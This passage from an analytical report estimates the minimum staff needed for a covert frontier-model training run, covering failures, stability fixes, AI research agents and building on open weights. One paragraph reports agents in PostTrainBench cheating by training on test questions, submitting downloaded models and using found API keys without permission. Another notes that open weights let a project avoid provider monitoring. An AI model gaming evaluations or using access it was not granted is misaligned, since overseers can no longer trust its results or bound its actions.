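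The expected number of interruptions is the total GPU-hours divided by m, the average number of GPU-hours between interruptions, so adding GPUs to finish sooner doesn't change it. Training a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro at Olmo 3's efficiency would take about 6.6 million H100-hours. At Llama 3's interruption rate, that run would be interrupted about 130 times, over four and a half months on 2,048 GPUs or about a month on 8,192. In a month, two people could handle a third of these interruptions by hand, but probably not all 130.

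### Spare servers and the people who repair them

Automatic restart works only if a healthy server is available to take over. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the LLM360 project trained its first K2 model on 480 GPUs with four spare servers for the 60 in use, and still had hardware problems almost every week. Solar Open had three spares for 60, but its operators often filled them with other jobs, so replacements were not always available. At the same ratios, 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers would need between 13 and 17 spares. Screening out unreliable servers also helps. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs that was in effective use 99 per cent of the time. Its operators excluded any machine that had failed before, even after repair, because such machines were more likely to fail again.

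Technicians still have to repair broken servers, but they usually work for the cloud provider or the data centre and would have no reason to know what the cluster was training. *ReviveMoE* notes that IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month on its AI clusters, and that many of those failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If those rates apply to servers, between five and 13 servers would fail each month in a 256-server cluster.

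Some outside helpers need to know more about the project. When Solar Open's operators first scaled up to 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours, although trials on two to four servers had shown no serious problem. Five organisations ran the cluster: the model developer, the cloud operator, and the suppliers of the scheduling software, GPUs and storage. Their engineers compared measurements and found that the servers were sending the storage system many small, scattered requests instead of a few large ones. Fixing this cut the loading time to less than eight minutes. Lablup concludes that no single team could have isolated the cause. Lablup sells scheduling software, so it may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a covert project with its own data centre would need staff with all of this knowledge or have to risk asking a supplier.

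### Loss spikes and divergence

Even when all the hardware works, a run can fail because training becomes unstable. After a spike, the loss sometimes recovers by itself within a few steps. If it stays high or keeps climbing, the run has diverged, and the team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The OPT-175B engineers had to deal with divergence as well as hardware faults. Each time training diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from a checkpoint at which two indicators still looked healthy. They also tried a different optimiser, but it soon stopped making progress and they switched back. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting one of the numerical settings fixed some divergences but not others, so the team could not simply repeat one procedure. The Falcon team followed a simpler rule: after a spike in the loss, it returned to the last good checkpoint and skipped the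 next billion tokens of text.

One common defence is gradient clipping. The gradient, g, is the list of corrections that the software calculates for the weights at each step. If its overall size ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c, the software shrinks the whole list:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

Gradient clipping limits how far a bad batch can move the weights. OPT's engineers lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run, which helped. Clipping does not remove the cause of large gradients.

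Large gradients can start in attention. For each token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with a key from each token it can look back at. The score for each pair is q·k/√d, where d is the length of the lists, and higher scores give a token more influence. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can grow steadily during training until one token gets almost all the influence, and the gradients then jump. This is a particular worry with the Muon optimiser, which Trinity and Kimi K2 both used.

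Developers have published two main ways to control the scores. Trinity uses QK normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before comparing them. Kimi K2's developers used QK-Clip, which lets the scores grow up to a threshold τ. After each update, QK-Clip finds the largest score S in each attention head (one of the many units that do these comparisons). If S exceeds τ, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by factors whose product is τ/S, for example √(τ/S) each, which brings the largest score back to τ.

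Other teams have since tried the K2 method on their own models, with mixed results. *DriveZero* (2026), on a vision model for self-driving cars, reports loss spikes without the clipping and none with it. With a threshold of 1,000, the largest score was 995, while with normalisation alone it reached 5,125. In Motif 3, a language model, several query heads share one set of keys, and repeated clipping shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero. The team had to change how it divided the shrinking between queries and keys (*Motif 3*, 2026). *Musec* (2026) found that, in a small model with a very high learning rate, training with Muon diverged with or without K2's clipping. A team can copy the method from a paper in a day, but it still needs someone who can notice when the method doesn't suit the model.

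Mixture-of-experts models have a further weakness, in the router that sends tokens to experts. A common way to keep the experts evenly busy is to give each one a bias, which the software raises or lowers by a fixed amount depending on whether the expert received too few or too many tokens. Because the adjustment is the same size however small the imbalance, the bias keeps overshooting. After Trinity's early attempts collapsed, the team changed the adjustment to

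Δb = λ · tanh(κ(n̄ − n)/n̄)

Here n is the number of tokens an expert received, n̄ is the average, and λ and κ are constants. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off for large ones, so the adjustment shrinks to zero as the expert's token count approaches the average. The team made five other changes at the same time.

### Shuffling the text

Uneven data can also make training unstable. The software usually fills training sequences from a stream of documents, and a very long document runs on into the next few sequences. A batch may then contain too much of one subject, so the model adjusts to that subject and then has to adjust back. Sirovatka and colleagues built a buffer that holds thousands of documents for each GPU. Whenever the software needs more text, it picks a document from the buffer at random, reads a piece and records where it stopped.

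The team tested the buffer in a small internal experiment. They measured kurtosis, which describes how extreme the outliers in a set of values are and is 3 for a bell curve. The buffer lowered the kurtosis of the gradient's size from 187 to 14.6. It also cut by 46 per cent the gap between how the model did on the worst part of each batch and on the batch as a whole. Without the buffer, the team would have needed batches seven times as large to narrow the gap as much.

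These figures are not from the run that produced Trinity Large. In that run, the team added the buffer only before the last of three data phases, after training on about 85 per cent of the tokens. The gap within batches then fell to less than a quarter of its earlier size, although the mixture of text changed at the same time and may explain some of the drop. Shuffling was an easy improvement that other teams can copy, but it cannot explain why the first 85 per cent of the run was stable.

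All three Trinity models finished training without a loss spike, not counting failed attempts in the first ten days. The team had little time on the cluster, so stability was one of its main reasons for choosing the normalisation method and several other parts of the design. Other large models have also trained stably. Llama 3 had few spikes and needed no intervention for divergence, which Meta attributed partly to small batches early in training. BLOOM had one spike and quickly recovered. A team that closely copies a proven design can reasonably expect a more stable run than OPT's engineers had, but if it changes the design, it may have to work out for itself why training collapses.

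### The bug with the fewest votes

OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5, which needed hundreds of people and most of the company's effort, had a fault that none of these methods would have caught. The job crashed between once every hundred steps and once every thousand. The engineers listed the possible causes and voted on them, and the fewest votes went to the true cause, a bug in torch.sum. This function adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software on which most AI developers build.

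OpenAI had written its own code for most of the heavy arithmetic and used PyTorch's standard functions only where speed hardly mattered, as engineers explain in the extracts on the page *gpt 4.5*. Its model therefore took a path through the PyTorch code that most users never reach. Someone found the bug by reading the code. According to Deciphr AI, correcting one line also fixed several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

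Automatic restart would probably have made this fault easier to miss. A crash every thousand steps does little to slow a run if the software reloads the last checkpoint by itself, and one engineer called such a crash "very easy to dismiss". Alarming signs are also common in healthy runs. An OpenAI engineer guessed that things that looked bad turned out fine about half the time. A small team would have fewer people to investigate these signs and would have to decide which ones deserved days of work.

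Some routines help narrow down the source of a fault. Meta found several numerical errors in Llama 3's software by splitting the model across GPUs in different ways and comparing the training losses. Repeated runs on one server can expose a chip that corrupts results. To use either method, a team needs a reason to suspect a fault or a reference to compare against. For example, Hugging Face noticed that its new model was learning too slowly by comparing it with checkpoints from an older one.

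Automatic restart has removed the need for round-the-clock staff, at least on clusters of a few thousand GPUs. Two engineers can now share on-call work that used to take four or five shift workers, and AI agents that watch runs may reduce it further. The team still needs someone who can tell a harmless fluctuation from a real fault, though one such person may be enough to find the cause. In the four-person team, the two people responsible for the training code and the cluster could share the callouts, so faults alone do not push the minimum above four. If either of them had never run a large job, the team would be short of the skill to diagnose faults, which automatic restart cannot supply.

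## Software and AI agents that replace staff

Automatic restart is one example of software doing what engineers used to do by hand. Most of a training run now depends on packages that anyone can download or services that anyone can rent, and the four-person team in the worked example is assumed to have access to both. Since 2025, AI agents have also begun to adapt those packages, start jobs and look for faults.

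### Packages and rented services

A free software package reduces a team's work without adding anyone to the project, because its developers don't need to know about the training run. A rented service shifts the work to the supplier's staff, who know at least that a customer is training a model.

| Kind of software | Examples | Work it takes over | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining frameworks | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan | Writing the code that splits the model and data among GPUs | Adapting that code to the design and the cluster |
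| Reinforcement-learning libraries | verl, OpenRLHF, TRL | Connecting the trainer to the serving software | Writing tasks and scoring rules |
| Serving engines | vLLM, SGLang | Almost the whole serving job, for a common design | Checking the answers, supporting unusual designs |
| Managed clusters (rented) | Amazon SageMaker HyperPod | Setting up servers and replacing faulty ones | Finding faults in the team's own code |
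| Hosted fine-tuning (rented) | Tinker | Cluster, distributed code and serving during post-training | Examples and tasks, and all of pretraining |

Ready-made software saves a lot of programming in reinforcement learning. A serving engine has to generate attempts at tasks on some GPUs while a trainer updates the weights on others, and the program must keep copying the new weights to the serving engine. Libraries such as verl, which engineers at ByteDance started, do this, but the team still has to supply the tasks, which probably takes more people than writing the software would, as DeepSeek's coding test suggests.

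Serving engines come closest to replacing a whole job. A team that copies a design with unusual parts, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's attention, must write support for those parts itself if the engine's developers haven't. It must also compare the engine's answers with those of a slower, trusted version to catch faults like the one that lowered Olmo Hybrid's test scores.

Hosted fine-tuning replaces more of the staff's work but suits fewer projects. With Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, a customer writes a short training program on an ordinary computer and the company runs it on its own GPUs, so the customer needs no staff to run a cluster. But Tinker works only on open-weight models that the company already hosts, and it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so a team can't use it for pretraining. All the training data also passes through the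 company's computers.

Software has reduced programming and hardware work much more than data work. No package chooses a data mixture or decides which trial results to trust. Free programs can run hundreds of public benchmarks, but a person still has to judge whether a small difference between two models is noise.

### What agents do inside the leading laboratories

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence is records of how OpenAI's researchers used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, a human intervened at least once in more than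 half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

According to the same report, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent's running time counts the same whether it pursues a bad idea or finds a bug.

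OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November is more useful here because it estimates how often agents succeed on their own for each type of work. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A Russian summary of the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds the rate for building training and evaluation environments. The table matches OpenAI's categories as closely as possible to the jobs in a training run.

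| Part of a training run | OpenAI's category | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the run | Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Starting runs | Launching training runs | 35% |
| Post-training tasks and tests | Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Serving software | Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Agents do best at watching training runs, which would otherwise need people on duty at night. Their weakness at model-serving code matters less to a small team than to OpenAI, because the team can download vLLM. The 29 per cent for environments matters most, because neither published recipes nor free packages fill that gap.

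These rates could be too high or too low for other teams. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the company warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). OpenAI's serving code is probably harder to work on than a small team's would be.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than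 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI may do large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. At every level observed so far, a person still sets and supervises the task.

Anthropic's best-known figure measures how much its models can speed up training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

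A large training run has much less room for improvement. Olmo 3's training already ran at about 41 per cent of its GPUs' peak speed, so more efficient code doing the same arithmetic could run at most about 2.4 times as fast (1/0.41). The test shows that agents are very good at tuning code when a program can score every attempt, but not that a team could train a large model with a fiftieth of the chips.

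A separate case from Anthropic is closer to the daily work of a small team. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours some teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

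Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measured effect of agents on headcount, but both have surveyed their research staff. OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents can do about as much as ten without. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was four times as much. At that rate, two or three people could do the work of ten.

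Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI models handle long tasks, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said its own research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Any fourfold gain has not yet visibly sped up AI progress. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026, according to IFP, an American policy think tank. That is weak evidence against the staff's estimates, since a shortage of computing power could slow progress however productive the researchers were.

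### Agents that post-train a model from start to finish

Outside researchers have tested agents on a more complete task, post-training a model. In each run of *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), an agent had ten hours and one H100 GPU to improve a small base model's score on one benchmark. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice. The agents got no starter code or data and had to find or make their own. The human baseline was the official post-trained version of each model, made by the developer's specialists.

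The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the official versions gained least. If b is the base model's score on a benchmark, h the official version's and s the agent's, each benchmark has a weight proportional to 1/(h − b). This makes the overall score easy to convert into the share of the human teams' improvement that an agent achieved, averaged over the seven benchmarks:

share = (1/7) Σ (sᵢ − bᵢ)/(hᵢ − bᵢ)

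In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. The base models scored 7.5 and the official versions 51.1, so the agent achieved 36 per cent of the improvement that humans did. Much of that gain took little skill. Rank and colleagues raised the base models' score to 18.1 without any training, by putting a few solved examples in their prompts, because base models often fail simply by answering in the wrong format.

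In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python functions. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to keep test questions out of the training data. Then it planned a training job that was far too long, and lost more than five hours when the job timed out 38 per cent of the way through. It cut the data to about a tenth and trained successfully. It fixed an error in the serving engine by downloading a missing file, and used its last 48 minutes for another round. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent. The run cost $4.62 in API fees, plus the GPU.

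Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a post-trained model they had downloaded. Others found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to catch forbidden shortcuts and gave the runs it caught the base model's score. A small team would need a similar check, since a model trained on the test questions can score very well and still be useless.

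By November, the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, ran newer models on the same benchmark. It also introduced a program of the same name that coordinates several agents. The table compares the main results with the March figures.

| Agent's model | Program that ran it | Score | Share of human improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
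| Official versions | Human teams | 51.1 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9 | 58% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Claude Code | 32.0 | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Claude Code | 31.7 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Claude Code | 23.2 | 36% |
| No agent, solved examples in the prompt | None | 18.1 | 24% |

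Results varied widely by task. On calling software functions, the models GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94 per cent, against 85 for the official versions. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, they scored 7.5 per cent against 29. The agents had only ten GPU-hours, whereas official post-training can take thousands. But the agents' task was narrower, because each had to improve only one score, while the official versions had to be good at many things.

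Better programs for running the agents helped about as much as better models. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent chooses methods from a library of more than 300 papers, and the system then changes one component at a time so that the agents can tell which changes helped. With the same GLM-5.2 model, it scored about 7 points higher than Claude Code. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human training experience as reusable instructions for planning, preparing data, training and evaluating. In TrainExplorer's comparison, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 19 to 27. The five newcomers in the earlier example lacked this kind of know-how, so such instructions could make up for part of their inexperience.

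The agents did all of this on one GPU, with models hundreds of times smaller than V4 Pro. They had no cluster to keep running, and the benchmark specified what to improve. For larger models, there is little evidence beyond companies' own claims. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

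Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do research when they have no benchmark to check their results against. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of API credit and rented GPUs for each. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question. They scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

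The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and the only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in the program that ran them. Nine of the 11 colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not solve.

The agents showed poor judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after trials too small to be conclusive, and finished with more than half of the API budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so it can't provide a reliable failure rate. The reviewers also had their own answers to the research questions, which may have made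 them harsher.

A team copying a published recipe doesn't need original research, so the rejections matter less than they seem to. But it does have to judge whether a small trial is big enough to trust, as Hugging Face's engineers did when they chose a data mixture, and these agents kept getting that judgment wrong.

### Could a handful of people direct the agents?

The case for a very small team is that free software supplies most of the code, agents do most of the remaining engineering, and a few people who know what they want can direct the agents. This assumes that outsiders can get the results that leading laboratories report, that agents able to complete tasks lasting a few hours can also handle the work of a training run lasting months, and that a secret project will have access to the agents.

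Outsiders get part of the benefit. The university groups behind PostTrainBench and the rejected papers used agents that anyone could buy, and the engineering worked. Agents may even do better with public packages than with a company's private code, because their training data includes the public code. But outsiders lack the people who direct the agents at OpenAI. Those researchers know what a good result looks like, and Infobae reports that some of them described agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the November report, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex. A team that copies its ideas from DeepSeek doesn't need to develop new ones, but it still needs someone to check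 the agents' work.

Arcee's 13 people spent six months on Trinity, or about 1,500 working days, not counting the suppliers' staff. As a rough calculation, suppose each day's work was one task of four to eight hours and agents completed 35 per cent of them alone, as at OpenAI in October. People would have to finish or repair the other 975. Four people have about 460 working days in six months, so they could keep up only if each repair took less than half a day on average. At the March rate of 13 per cent, they would have about 1,300 repairs and barely a third of a day for each. The four-person team looks more plausible at the October rate than at the March rate, but the margin is still thin.

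Letting agents retry a task can improve these odds. If three attempts were independent and each had a 35 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 73 per cent of the time. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the figure would be lower. Retrying also helps only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can check whether training code runs faster or a job restarts, but it can't easily check whether a data mixture will still be right at full size, and it may miss a fault like Hugging Face's repeated random numbers. A person has to find such faults, and has more to inspect when agents produce more work.

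This balance is changing quickly. OpenAI's rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. An inspector who set a minimum team size in 2026 would need to revise it within a year or two.

A covert project's access to agents depends on whose models the agents use. The companies behind closed models run them on their own computers, so they receive every instruction and every piece of code that a customer's agent reads. They can keep records, refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic already has a monitor check every action by its own agents on its internal platform before it takes effect, and in August this covered more than a billion decisions. If a provider did the same for customers, a covert project that relied on its closed model would give one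 more organisation evidence of its existence, even if the agents never raised an alarm.

Open-weight models avoid this, because a project can run them on its own machines. They trail the frontier on general tests, but the gap on post-training work has narrowed. In March, the best open-weight agent on PostTrainBench, GLM-5, scored 13.9 against Claude Opus 4.6's 23.2. In November, the best closed model tested was GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 scored within 5 points of it, and GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer beat it. The November comparison left out newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the gap is probably wider. Part of the open models' gain may also come from the software they ran in, which was OpenCode in March and Claude Code in November. GLM-4.7, an older open model, did no better than an untrained base model in March, but scored 33.4 with ANDES, a tool that helps agents generate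 training data. A team could therefore get much of the benefit of a better agent by improving the software around an open model.

Running agents in-house takes chips instead. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Rank and colleagues put the rent of an H100 at up to $3 an hour, so $2,400 would rent about 33 H100s for a full day. List prices include the company's profit, so this probably overstates the number of chips needed. Four people working at the median rate would occupy about 130 H100s, or 7 per cent of a 2,000-GPU cluster. At the heavy users' rate they would need almost 1,300, and training would slow to a third of its speed unless the project had more GPUs. A project can use agents heavily in the weeks before pretraining, when the cluster is often idle, but during the run each extra agent takes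 chips from training.

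## Starting from open or stolen weights

A team can skip some of the jobs in a training run, mainly pretraining, by starting from a model that another developer has already trained. Pretraining takes far more text than any later stage. For Trinity Large, Arcee used 850 times as many tokens in pretraining as in tuning the first chat version.

### What a team can download

Developers can publish weights from different stages of training. Arcee AI released three versions of Trinity Large from the same run. TrueBase is a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, after 10 trillion tokens. Base is the model at the end of pretraining. Preview is the model after further light training to follow instructions.

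Someone who only wants to use a model can take Preview, or any other finished chat model, and needs no training staff. A team with its own post-training data would usually prefer Base, because a finished model has already been trained to answer in its developer's style, and the team might have to undo some of that training. TrueBase suits a team that wants to add knowledge. Arcee saved it before the last phase of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate and usually switch to better text. Adding a lot of new knowledge after that phase usually requires raising the learning rate again, which can damage what the model learned earlier.

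Most developers publish less than this. K2-Horizon is an exception. In it, Han and colleagues document pretraining, mid-training, post-training and deployment for six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and in the team's own tests it came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against GLM-5.2 and three other open-weight models. If outside testers confirm these results, K2-Horizon is much closer than Olmo 3 or SmolLM3 to being a complete recipe for a near-frontier model.

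The strongest open-weight models are already near-frontier on most measures, so a party to an agreement could download one instead of training its own. It would need only someone to run the model. Developers cannot recall published weights, and a download is too ordinary to attract attention (Trinity-Large-Preview was downloaded about 1,750 times in one month). The party would need a covert training project only if it wanted something the public models lack.

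### Which jobs disappear

The table covers the eight jobs for three kinds of project. The last row combines jobs in the same way as the four-person example.

| Job | Use a finished model | Post-train a raw base | Continue pretraining, then post-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Gone | Gone | Back, for less text |
| Architecture | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Distributed-training code | Gone | Smaller | Back |
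| Cluster operation | Smaller | Remains | Remains |
| Post-training data and environments | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Post-training runs | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Evaluation | Smaller | Remains | Remains |
| Serving software | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| **Training staff** | **None** | **3** | **4** |

In the middle column, person A has no pretraining data to prepare and can take over some of person D's post-training tasks. Person B has no architecture to choose and can use a free reinforcement-learning library, so one engineer can do the rest of B's work as well as person C's. This reduces the team to three people. If the team continues pretraining, all the work except choosing the architecture returns, and it needs four people again.

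Starting from existing weights lets a team skip pretraining, the longest stage, but the team only shrinks from four people to three. Although pretraining uses most of the training text, much of the labour goes into writing tasks and judging results, which the team still has to do. The larger benefit is that the team no longer needs someone who has led a large pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning can still fail in its own ways, though. In *INTELLECT-3*, a report on the model of the same name, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) found that the copy of the model that generates attempts and the copy that learns from them can give quite different probabilities for the same token, even when their weights are identical. If uncorrected, this can crash a run several days in. To prevent this, they ignored any token for which the ratio of the two probabilities fell outside a set range. Generating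 attempts also took 44 of the run's 60 servers, so serving software matters more here than in a project that spends most of its time on pretraining.

The supply of tasks is improving. Senghaas and colleagues trained on about 21,000 mathematics problems, 29,000 science questions, 9,000 programming exercises and 12,000 logic puzzles, drawn largely from earlier public collections, and published the environments. With its MiMo models, Xiaomi has released environments, a reinforcement-learning framework and a 9-billion-parameter model for others to practise on (*MiMo-V2.6* (2026)). *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) adds an open pipeline for making examples of agents at work. Its developers used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but had the resources to test reinforcement learning only on an 8-billion-parameter one. A small team with plenty of chips could start with far more material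 than DeepSeek's report provides.

### Teams that built on other people's weights

Three companies have shown how much a team can achieve by starting from existing weights: Prime Intellect, which managed the Trinity cluster and made INTELLECT-3; Deep Cogito, an American start-up; and Cursor, which makes a widely used program for writing code with AI.

| Model | Starting weights | Training added | People credited |
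|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 (December 2025) | GLM-4.5-Air base | Two months on 512 H200s | 22 |
| Cogito v2.1 (late 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 base | Post-training | Not known |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | Kimi K2.5 | More pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning | 54 |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Kimi K2.5 | The same, with many more tasks | Not known |

INTELLECT-3 gives the clearest comparison between a small team's post-training and the original developer's, because Z.ai had post-trained the same base model and published the result as GLM-4.5-Air. The version from Prime Intellect's team of 22 beat GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues ran. It scored 88 per cent against 82 on the 2025 AIME competition and 69 against 62 on a programming test, but only 74 against 73 on GPQA Diamond. The scores are the company's own, though it published the tests so that others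 can repeat them. Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which is more than three times the size of INTELLECT-3, scored higher on five of the six.

The two months on 512 H200s, including trial runs, come to about 740,000 GPU-hours. Allowing for the faster chips Arcee used, this is less than a quarter of the compute in Trinity Large's 33-day pretraining run.

According to Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1*, the company took an openly licensed DeepSeek base model from November 2024 and did the post-training in-house. The Decoder's *The best open weight LLM from a US company* guessed that the base was an earlier DeepSeek model, since V3's base did not appear until December. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* lists it as V3, which is more likely because V3 and Cogito v2.1 both have 671 billion parameters. The base was nearly a year old when Deep Cogito claimed that the result was the best open-weight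 model from an American company. In *Cogito v2 Preview*, the company had rated an earlier version as level with the latest open models but behind OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) explains how Cursor chose between three open models. The company tested their factual knowledge about programming, how well they kept track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted its private code. DeepSeek V3.2 was best at the last two, but Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 because it answered 83 per cent of the factual questions correctly, against DeepSeek's 69, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The company ignored scores on multi-step coding tasks because reinforcement learning can change them so much.

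The team then trained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, and used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that resembled its customers' work. Chan and colleagues compared the resulting model, Composer 2, with Kimi on three tests. On CursorBench, a private test built from the work of Cursor's own engineers, the score rose from 36 to 61, just below GPT-5.4's 64. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, it rose from 47 to 62. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairing real software in several programming languages, Cursor measured a rise from 65 to 74, but Moonshot had reported 73 for Kimi. The real improvement may therefore be much smaller on public tests than on CursorBench, which most resembles Composer's training.

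Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi weights. handyai's *Model Drop* reports that it scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 69, level with Opus 4.7 but 13 points behind GPT-5.5. These tests cover only programming, so they cannot show that Composer is near-frontier in the sense used here, which requires several kinds of work.

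### Why these teams were not smaller

Prime Intellect and Cursor started from open weights, but their teams were about as large as the one that pretrained Trinity Large from scratch. Prime Intellect credits 22 people and Cursor 54, compared with 20 to 50 for Trinity Large.

Both companies did more than the job required. Prime Intellect's 22 people also wrote a reinforcement-learning framework, a library of environments and a system for running untrusted code, and other teams can now download much of that work. Cursor's staff wrote their own low-level code for the chips, including a new version of a compact number format, because the original had made training unstable. Their code also used a fast but inexact method of division that made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Cursor's list of contributors includes at least two of the company's founders, who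 may have done little of the training work, but leaves out the staff of Fireworks AI, which ran the model while it generated attempts.

Cursor also did a lot of its own training. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). He was answering critics, so he may have overstated Cursor's share. Epoch AI's speculative estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so by Robinson's figure Cursor would have added nearly 2 × 10^25, about 13 times the computation in Trinity's pretraining. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the company's share rose to 85 per cent for Composer 2.5.

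Cursor did not mention Kimi when it released Composer 2. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours a developer found an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in the program's responses. A co-founder then admitted that leaving Kimi out had been a mistake. Because an announcement may leave out the developer that did the pretraining, anyone collecting examples of small teams with strong models has to check what each team started from. The Composer team would be much larger than 54 if it included Moonshot's staff.

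### What the starting weights limit

A better base model gives a better result for the same amount of post-training. Chan and colleagues tested this by training copies of a smaller Qwen model on code for three different lengths of time, then giving each copy the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's code also earned higher rewards.

It is less clear how far further training can improve a base model. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its team stopped, and further training on the Kimi base added six points on SWE-bench Multilingual between March and May 2026, so neither team had reached the limit of its base. The limit is probably lower for knowledge than for skills, judging by how Cursor chose its base. Cursor tested what each candidate knew, but expected reinforcement learning to change how well the model handled long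 tasks.

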